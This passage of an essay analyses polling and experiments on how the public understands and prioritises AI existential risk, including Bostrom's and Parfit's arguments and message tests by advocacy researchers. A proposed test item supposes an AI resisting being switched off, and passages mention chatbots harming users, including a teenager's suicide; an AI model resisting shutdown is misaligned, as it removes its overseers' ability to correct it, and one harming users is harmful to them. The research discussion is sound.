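Rethink Priorities did not code the comments of people who agreed with the statement, many of whom had only repeated that AI was dangerous. Researchers therefore know more about why people doubted the statement than about why others agreed with it. Someone who agreed because they expected robots to turn vengeful would have misunderstood the argument at least as badly as someone who thought AI could not be dangerous without emotions, but the figures would not show that misunderstanding.

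The public does seem to accept the first step of the argument, that AI will eventually become more intelligent than people. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, 67% of Americans thought this at least moderately likely, three times the share who said the same of extinction within 50 years. The time periods differ, but a gap this large suggests that many people accept superintelligence and doubt a later step. They may doubt that it would have bad goals or that it would defeat people, and we can't tell which from a question about extinction.

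Many people also doubt that machines will ever be conscious. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, participants rated the likelihood that a computer could become conscious at an average of 2.28 on a scale from 1 to 5. This doubt is compatible with Bostrom's argument, which requires a system that plans well, whether or not it feels anything. It is a misunderstanding only if someone concludes that an unconscious machine must be safe. Quinnipiac found that more Americans worried about people misusing AI than about AI acting by itself, but the majority may have considered both dangers and judged misuse to be the greater one.

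Even people who work with AI describe it in ways that hardly fit Bostrom's machine. Anthis and colleagues interviewed 44 AI professionals about topics the software had found, holding 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Anthis found the participants through AI events on LinkedIn and coded the transcripts alone. The three main debates he and his colleagues identified were how to build AI, how fast to develop it, and whether it is more like a tool or a coworker. One participant, called Paul, said that an AI following orders could not be an agent of evil, and that the blame lay with whoever gave the order. Another, Raymond, thought that people were planning to enslave something more powerful than themselves, and doubted that it would end well.

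Bostrom's paperclip maker causes harm that nobody ordered and bears no grudge, so it is neither an obedient tool nor a resentful slave. A third participant, a researcher at a leading laboratory, came closer to the real dispute by doubting that current systems have any overarching goal. The participants were not members of the general public, and their employers and training probably shaped their answers, but most other people are unlikely to understand the risk more clearly.

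### Time to correct a mistake

Researchers have hardly asked the public about the fourth step, that humanity might get no second try. The closest evidence is that 22% of doubters told Rethink Priorities that AI was not a threat yet. Many of them thought this was reason enough not to make AI risk a priority now.

Expecting to have enough time to fix problems is sensible when a danger gives clear warning and allows repairs after the first accident. It doesn't answer the argument that the first serious failure of AI could leave no chance to recover. Some respondents may have had unstated reasons to expect enough time, such as a belief that AI will improve slowly, and others may never have considered that possibility. Their comments were too short to tell which.

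Even if researchers know whether people expect a slow or a sudden end, they can't infer whether those people think humanity could stop it once it began. Someone who imagines a gradual extinction may think humanity could stop it halfway, or may agree with Kasirzadeh that a society can lose its ability to correct itself little by little.

### The people who would never be born

Psychologists have tested the fifth step more directly, though without mentioning AI. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) turned Parfit's comparison into an experiment with 1,251 Britons and 855 Americans. Most participants ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity as second, and one that kills everyone as the worst. The researchers then asked these participants whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or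 between 80% and everyone dying.

Parfit chose the second because of the future that would be lost. Schubert and colleagues describe people who give this answer as finding extinction "uniquely bad". The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the question.

| Version of the question | Britons who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans who did |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
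| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors eventually enjoy a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

Without help, fewer than a quarter of people gave Parfit's answer, that going from near-extinction to extinction is a greater loss than going from no catastrophe to near-extinction. More gave it when the question was about zebras, or about humans being sterilised rather than killed. This suggests that sympathy for the people killed keeps many from noticing that the species has ended.

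The figures also help to separate misunderstanding from disagreement. Among the Britons, 23% gave Parfit's answer unprompted. The reminder added 27 points, which is roughly the share who agreed with him once they had thought about the future. The promise of a happy future added another 27, presumably people who cared about the future but did not expect it to be especially good. The remaining 23% still thought the first difference was greater. (The versions went to different people, so these shares are approximate, and some participants may have guessed what the reminder was for.)

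People in the last group have not necessarily misunderstood anything. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) objects that the field's dominant definition of existential risk, based on the loss of vast amounts of future value, reflects utilitarian and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share. The experiment partly supports this objection, since a third of Americans rejected Parfit's answer even when the future described was a utopia. But more people changed their answer after reading a short text than kept their original answer, so the public's indifference to future generations is less firm than responses to the plain question suggest.

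Coleman and colleagues appear to have found the opposite. They gave 185 Americans a list of reasons why extinction might be good or bad. People agreed most strongly that it would destroy all human progress, betray a duty to protect future generations and cause pain to those who died. The first two reasons concern more than the deaths themselves. However, the list reminds people of the future, as Schubert's reminder did, and they can endorse every item without deciding which matters most. Both results make sense if people recognise the loss of the future when someone mentions it but seldom think of it themselves.

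### Where AI ranks among causes of extinction

When people compare AI with other dangers, it comes well down the list. The table combines YouGov's American poll of August 2025 with two British surveys, one of them also by YouGov. In both YouGov polls, people chose up to three likely causes from a list. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, instead gave 1,452 adults three blank spaces to fill in. They used GPT-4o-mini to sort the answers and checked its work by hand.

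| Cause of extinction | Americans choosing from a list, 2025 | Britons choosing from a list, 2023 | Britons filling in blanks, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 55% | 42% |
| Climate change | 34% | 38% | 58% |
| Pandemic | 26% | 29% | 37% |
| Asteroid | 22% | 20% | 25% |
| AI or robots | 16% | 17% | 9% |

(In the last column, the nuclear category includes other weapons of mass destruction, and asteroids include other events in space.)

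Among Americans, AI came just ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis (15%) and a religious apocalypse (12%). The share of Britons who chose AI had risen quickly from 5% in 2016, with most of the growth coming after February 2022, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023).

Almost everyone filled in all three blanks, whereas people choosing from YouGov's list picked about two causes each. Other things being equal, every cause should have scored higher in the blanks. Climate change, pandemics and asteroids did, but AI's share was only about half what it was with YouGov's list. Elsey and Moss suggest that some people may find extinction by AI plausible but not think of it unprompted, and that others may think of it but fear looking silly unless a pollster's list makes it seem a respectable answer.

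People can take the risk from AI seriously and still rank it low. YouGov found that 43% of Americans were concerned about AI ending humanity, but two months later only 16% chose it when asked to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% may leave it out because three other dangers seem more probable. The limit of three also distorts comparisons between groups. In August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI, but 56% of Democrats had used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans.

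The rankings suggest that people use the word "extinction" loosely. Eleven percent of Americans chose the bees dying out. Nuclear war and climate change could kill enormous numbers of people, but killing everyone is much harder. If many respondents meant a terrible disaster when they chose nuclear war, some of those who chose AI probably did too.

### Why most people can reject "p(doom)"

*P(doom) versus AI optimism* seems to contradict the polls in which majorities see AI as a threat to humanity. In June 2023, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 Americans recruited through Prolific, some of whom had first spent at least ten minutes with a chatbot. Most participants disagreed with statements on the researchers' own scale, such as "I worry that AI will take over the world" and "I worry that AI is very bad", and views of AI were generally more positive than negative. Lonely or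 neurotic participants tended to view AI less favourably, and those at ease with technology more favourably.

PsyPost published an account of the study almost three years later. *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) explained p(doom) as the expectation that AI could cause extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. Guingrich and Graziano had defined it as the probability that AI will take over the world, and their second statement is not about takeover, extinction or collapse. A reader of the article would reasonably have assumed that the participants had rejected a claim about extinction.

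The study's findings conflicted little with other polls of the time. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 46% of Americans were concerned about AI ending humanity, so most were either unconcerned or unsure. The majorities of September 2026 came after three more years of advances. They also included people who saw only a moderate risk, who could still disagree with a statement about worrying that AI *will* take over. The study's conclusion that extreme views are not the norm holds even in that month's Politico poll, in which only 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity.

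### Which misunderstandings the media may teach

The most common gaps in public understanding of existential risk resemble the gaps in the coverage, but the coverage may not have caused them. Lectures and headlines reduce existential risk to human extinction, and most people picture it that way. They might do so anyway, because "the end of humanity" suggests death. No experiment has compared people who heard Bostrom's wider definition with people who heard only about extinction.

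Films are an obvious possible source of the idea that a dangerous machine must be conscious or malicious. Anthis and colleagues attribute the image of AI as humanlike science-fiction technology to decades of films such as *The Terminator*, but they did not measure any such effect. People in the focus groups used films to interpret a real event when they brought up killer robots after hearing about the Hugging Face incident, but this doesn't show that they would have understood the event better without the films. Menacing pictures and humanlike wording made little difference to people's attitudes in the experiments, though the researchers did not ask participants why an AI might be dangerous.

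The belief that AI only does what people tell it to could come from business news, which presents AI as a product and is far more common than coverage of extinction, but it could equally come from years of using ordinary software. Comparisons with climate change may encourage people to think there will be time to respond, but people often wait until a danger is visible before acting on many other risks too. Both links between coverage and belief are plausible but untested.

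The best-supported case is the omission of future generations. None of the three TED talks about AI argued for the fifth step, and Schubert and colleagues showed that a short reminder of it roughly doubled the share of people who gave Parfit's answer. A speaker who included the point would therefore probably change how some listeners saw the stakes. This evidence is indirect, because the reminder was a paragraph in a survey that didn't specify what caused the catastrophe.

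Anthis and colleagues also worry that "superintelligence is coming, so regulate it" gets shortened to "superintelligence is coming," which excites investors. Their example is Sam Altman, who has said Yudkowsky's warnings were important in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman is a poor example of misunderstanding, since he had every opportunity to learn the whole argument and drew a different conclusion from it.

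### A test of comprehension

No published experiment appears to have measured how well people understand the argument for existential risk before and after encountering it in the media. Hou and colleagues used a comprehension test, but only to exclude participants who had not read the text properly. Field asked AI experts which safety concepts they knew and found that those least familiar with the concepts tended to worry least, but did not examine whether reading about them improved understanding.

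Clearer Thinking randomly gave 403 people either one-sentence definitions of 16 concerns about AI or the same definitions with longer descriptions, then asked how concerned they were. A researcher could use the same kind of random assignment to measure understanding instead. One group would watch a short lecture, another would watch a scenario video, a third would read a news report, and a fourth would read a plain explanation of all five steps. A control group would see something about AI that did not mention catastrophe. A few general questions beforehand would measure what people already understood, but people would learn from a full test what to look for.

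Afterwards, everyone would describe in their own words how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, and coders who did not know the groups would mark the answers. Participants would then judge cases they had not seen before:

- Everyone survives, but under a system that nobody can ever change. Does this meet Bostrom's definition?
- An AI feels nothing and has the goal of improving crop yields. Why might it still resist being switched off?
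- A company plans to release a superintelligence and fix any faults later. What would Bostrom say is wrong with the plan?
- Why would Parfit think the death of everyone far worse than the death of 80%?

The questions should name Bostrom and Parfit so that they test whether people understand a view, whether or not they share it. Naming them also avoids a dispute over the right answers. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves compares several definitions and finds that extinction alone does not cover every case of interest, but she considers many of the arguments for preferring one definition to another far from conclusive. Questions about what participants themselves believe would come last. PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* describes a useful model for these, a scale that separately measures whether people believe a divine force will cause the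 end of the world, how much influence they think a person has over it, and whether they think it will be good or bad.

If the cases offered four answers each, a quarter of people would be right by guessing. When 40% chose correctly, the share who actually knew would be about

(0.40 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 20%.

With about 390 people in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% correct. Five groups would need just under 2,000 people, fewer than a fifth of the number Hoes and Gilardi recruited, plus extra for dropouts before a second test a month later. The results could also reveal a talk that helped its audience understand the argument better but left them believing it less. The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys would have recorded such a talk as a failure.

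## Why concern seldom becomes a priority

Most American voters who think AI will probably wipe out humanity do not rank it among their most important issues. In a poll by The Argument, 27% of voters called extinction by AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and still left AI out of their top two.

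The same figures show how little difference the belief made. Of every 100 voters, 27 thought extinction likely and 25 of those left AI out, so only 2 ranked it, or about 7% of the group. Among the other 73 voters, 4 ranked it, or about 5%. People who expected AI to destroy humanity were therefore hardly more likely than anyone else to make it a priority. (Rounding means that the 7% could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%.)

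### How the question produces the gap

People asked for the top two issues have to leave out almost all the others. Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked 1,004 likely voters to choose the biggest and second biggest issues facing the country from a list of 16. The cost of living, political corruption, and jobs and the economy together received nearly half of all choices. AI was chosen by 4% of voters, compared with 6% for the environment and climate change and 8% for crime. Yet 39% of the same voters thought AI would do humanity more harm than good.

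Even the 4% figure may be partly due to AI being on the list. Echelon Insights' *October 2025 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2025) used the same kind of question but did not include AI among its 15 issues. Voters could choose AI only by writing it in under "something else", and just 5% wrote in anything. People also rarely name AI unprompted. In AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a December survey of the public's priorities for the coming year, adults named problems in their own words. Immigration came first with 44% and taxes came tenth with 13%, while AI was not in the top ten.

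About 5% of Americans name AI as a priority when they can choose only two, but questions that let people rate each issue separately give much higher figures. *Factbox-Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections* (Lange, 2026) reports that, just before the November 2026 midterms, 42% of registered voters said limiting data centre construction was very important or the most important issue. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten American adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

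The format of the question explains most of the drop from concern to priority, but not why AI ranks below crime or health care, since every issue on a list faces the same limit.

### Eighteen messages about AI

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Philip Trippenbach and three co-authors, offers a psychological explanation. The four work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, which do advocacy and communication work. They take extinction seriously and want public pressure for rules that would reduce the risk, so they have no obvious motive to play it down. They do have a professional interest in finding that campaigns need better messages.

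An October 2025 survey tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The aim was to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18).

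This method is called maximum difference scaling. In its simplest form, a message that appeared 100 times, and that people chose as the best 40 times and the worst 15 times, would score

(40 − 15) ÷ 100 = +0.25.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. These results are less uniform than the abstract's description of existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

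Every question produces one best message and one worst, so the scores balance out around zero and some theme has to come last. The scores therefore don't show whether any of the 18 messages would have persuaded people to sign a petition, which nobody in the study had the chance to do. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about extinction. In the mental health theme, one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the average, which rose to zero without it. One or two clumsily worded messages could have lowered the score for existential risk in the same way.

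Even concern about jobs, the winning theme, may not lead to much political action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but seldom saw them as a reason to contact a politician. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

### What people worry about and what they look up

In June 2025, before the message test, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. When they rated worries about AI one at a time, 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues, citing this survey and others, also put concern about losing control of AI at around 60%. Loss of control therefore worries about as many people as unemployment does, and ranks lower only when people have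 to choose between concerns.

Trippenbach and his colleagues also looked at Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but remained rare compared with searches for "AI suicide". The Bletchley Park summit had little effect on them. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. "AI extinction" rose slightly in the same weeks, apparently because of the same story.

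The timing suggests that a boy's death made more people curious about regulation than any warning from scientists had. But Google Trends shows searches relative to the highest point on the chart, so "near zero" may still be many people. The chart would also miss anyone who read about Hinton's fears and might have searched for his name instead. The data end a year before Coxon's resignation.

### Three borrowed explanations

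Trippenbach and his colleagues think that people avoid thoughts of death, misjudge exponential growth and ignore dangers with no link to their own lives. All three explanations come from research on other subjects, and the researchers say they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this happens with messages about AI.

The idea about death comes from terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, reminders of death make people cling to their existing view of the world and dismiss whatever reminded them. The evidence cited for it includes studies of cancer patients and advertising. The theory now has less support than it used to. In a project published in 2022, more than a dozen American laboratories repeated one of its classic experiments and failed to find the effect.

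The message test also counts against the idea that thoughts of death put people off. Messages about children came second, although people in the focus groups associated that theme with the suicides of two teenagers. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also did better than those about existential risk, although they evoke death on an enormous scale.

People's tendency to underestimate exponential growth is a more plausible obstacle. Something that doubles every year will be 1,024 times as large after ten years, and experiments since the 1970s have found that most people guess far too low. A person who makes this mistake will find it hard to believe a story like *AI 2027*, in which each AI speeds up work on the next. This would fit YouGov's finding that few Americans expect AI to be much better at research in ten years than it is now. The mistake would explain why people doubt that extinction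 is likely, or expect it to be far off. But it does less to explain why the quarter of voters who already think extinction is likely don't make it a priority, unless they expect it so far in the future that they reasonably put immediate needs like rent first.

The remaining explanation is the lack of personal reference, which fits the message test best. Psychologists found in 1977 that people remember a word better if they have considered whether it describes them. Remembering words is very different from deciding how to vote, but jobs and children are closer to most people's lives than a takeover by superintelligence. Opposition to data centres also fits the pattern. In a poll cited in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 72% of respondents opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

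However, mental health is at least as personal as employment, and it did much worse. The test also compared different topics, so it could not isolate the effect of personal reference. A researcher could isolate it by writing several messages about extinction alone, some referring to "humanity" and others to the reader's own town and family.

Jain likewise thinks that AI remains a theoretical danger to voters until they see it in their own lives. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most common. Jain compares this to abortion before 2022, when polls gave little warning of how much the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans. A colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, worried that it would take a crisis to make AI matter to people. Waiting for a crisis could work for unemployment, because a government can respond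 to a wave of layoffs. It would not work for extinction if the fourth step of Bostrom's argument is right, because the crisis that convinced everyone might leave no survivors.

### The film about nuclear war

On 20 November 1983, around 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear missiles destroy Kansas City and the survivors die slowly of radiation sickness. President Ronald Reagan had seen it in advance and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. The film's reception counts against the view that people ignore warnings of mass death.

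Trippenbach and his colleagues raise this objection themselves in a footnote, and accept that the film influenced public opinion and policy. They reply that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983, because every schoolchild had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many millions of people had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

This is a reasonable defence of the explanation that people lack a personal reference for the risk, but it means dropping the explanation that they avoid thinking about death. If a film about the death of a whole city could hold half the country's attention, mortality alone does not stop people from engaging. The defence also works better for Europe and Japan than for the film's American audience. By 1983 the Second World War had been over for 38 years, and most living Americans had been born after it. No city on the American mainland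 had been bombed, so Americans knew the destruction mainly from pictures.

Viewers already had images of nuclear destruction from Hiroshima, and *The Day After* (1983) gave them more, set among farmers, students and a doctor in Kansas. It showed a danger few viewers had experienced happening to people like them. A film about AI could try the same, but it would have no Hiroshima to refer to, so the audience would have to take more on trust. Nuclear weapons were also already a major political issue when the film aired. About a million people had marched against them in New York the year before, so frightened viewers had a movement to join.

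### Doubt, helplessness and party politics

People may also leave AI out for reasons that have little to do with the wording of a message. Some of the 27% may not believe what they told the pollster. It is easy to say that extinction is likely, and if many people said so casually, they would rank AI no higher than other voters do, which is roughly what happened.

Polling on climate change gives a reason for caution about treating low priority as a sign of insincerity. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 34% of Americans chose climate change as a likely cause of human extinction, but only 6% of likely voters put the environment among their top two issues in Puck's survey the following July. Few people would conclude from this gap that respondents were only pretending to believe in climate change. A better test of sincerity would be to let participants donate part of their payment to an AI safety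 group, and see whether they give more if they consider extinction likely.

Others may believe in the danger but think that nothing can be done. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that 79% of Americans worry that the government has no plan for the displacement of entire industries. AP-NORC's *2026* found that only 11% were confident that the government could deal with the problems that mattered to them. But this pessimism applied to every issue, and 44% still named immigration as a priority. Most people also seem to have some idea of what should be done about AI, since 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies in the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026. They might, however, support standards without expecting Congress to pass any.

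A more convincing explanation is that the parties do not clearly compete over AI. Campaigns spend their money on issues they think will win votes, and voters hear about those issues for months. Many voters cannot tell which side they are on when it comes to AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found in a July survey that 51% of adults agreed with neither party's policies on AI. In the same month, 22% of likely voters told Puck they were unsure whether they approved of Donald Trump's handling of AI, compared with 3% each for the economy and immigration.

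Voters who wanted the government to take AI's risks more seriously had no obvious party to reward. By September, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to tell YouGov that the risks were very serious. Yet *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more to handle AI. *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that most voters thought neither the Trump administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough.

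Politicians have little reason to make AI risk a priority while they think voters care about other things. In the spring of 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Of these staff, 93% named inflation and the cost of living, and 6% named AI or data centres. If staff advise candidates accordingly, voters hear little about AI and rank it low, which confirms the staff's belief.

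An issue can matter to people without dividing the parties. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports growing concern about AI's effect on the environment, and data centres became a campaign issue in many places because residents of both parties objected to them. Residents could put pressure on the local councils that decided whether to let companies build data centres, but councils make no such decisions about superintelligence.

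### Whether to lead with extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should begin with jobs, children and relationships. They argue that anger over a chatbot's part in a teenager's suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against a more dangerous system. Their precedent is environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy. They admit that the plan could stall, since lawmakers might pass an age limit for chatbots, feel they had dealt with AI, and go no further.

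Others think that anyone who fears extinction should say so plainly. In a June 2025 essay, Nate Soares argued that listeners react badly to speakers who seem embarrassed by their own beliefs. The best reason to speak plainly is honesty. A campaigner who expects everyone to die, but talks only about jobs because that message tests well, is hiding the main reason for the campaign, and the public may trust campaigners less if it finds out.

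The plain message also makes it clearer what to ask for. If unemployment is the problem, better benefits or a guaranteed job might solve it, but neither would stop a company from training a superintelligence. Someone who wants a treaty to prevent that training will eventually have to explain why the treaty is necessary.

Supporters of the plain message can also point to events since the message test. Trippenbach and his colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was no strong evidence of growing concern about existential risk. A year later, Coxon's posts had drawn more than 150 million views, and majorities told pollsters that they wanted AI development to slow down or stop. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligence at all. This shows that a warning of extinction can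 reach a huge audience, but not that the message caused the change in opinion.

The message test cannot settle the dispute because it compared single sentences, whereas a campaign can talk about both jobs and extinction in the same speech. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction did not make people less concerned about present harms, so a speaker would probably lose little by mentioning both. Researchers could tell one group only about jobs, another only about extinction and a third about both, then count how many people in each group write to their representative.

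### AI's rank after September 2026

If the news of September 2026 made AI a priority, AI should have risen in rankings of issues before the midterm elections on 3 November. In a poll described before September in Gizmodo's *Americans recognize AI as a wealth inequality machine, pollsters find*, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues, but its importance had already grown more than that of any other.

AI was not near the top of voters' priorities in autumn 2026. In *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, Hartig (2026) reported that 84% of registered voters considered the economy very important to their vote. At the end of October, Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, listed the economy, health care and the war with Iran as voters' leading priorities. Lange reported that, when people chose the single issue that would decide their vote, 48% chose the cost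 of living, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration. That left 13% for all other issues, including AI, health care and crime.

A smaller rise could easily have gone unnoticed. No pollster appears to have published results for the same ranking question from both before and after Coxon's resignation. Puck's July question would be a good one to repeat, because a poll of another thousand voters would probably detect a rise from 4% to 7%. Such a rise would still leave AI behind crime, but it would nearly double the share of voters who consider AI one of the country's two biggest problems.
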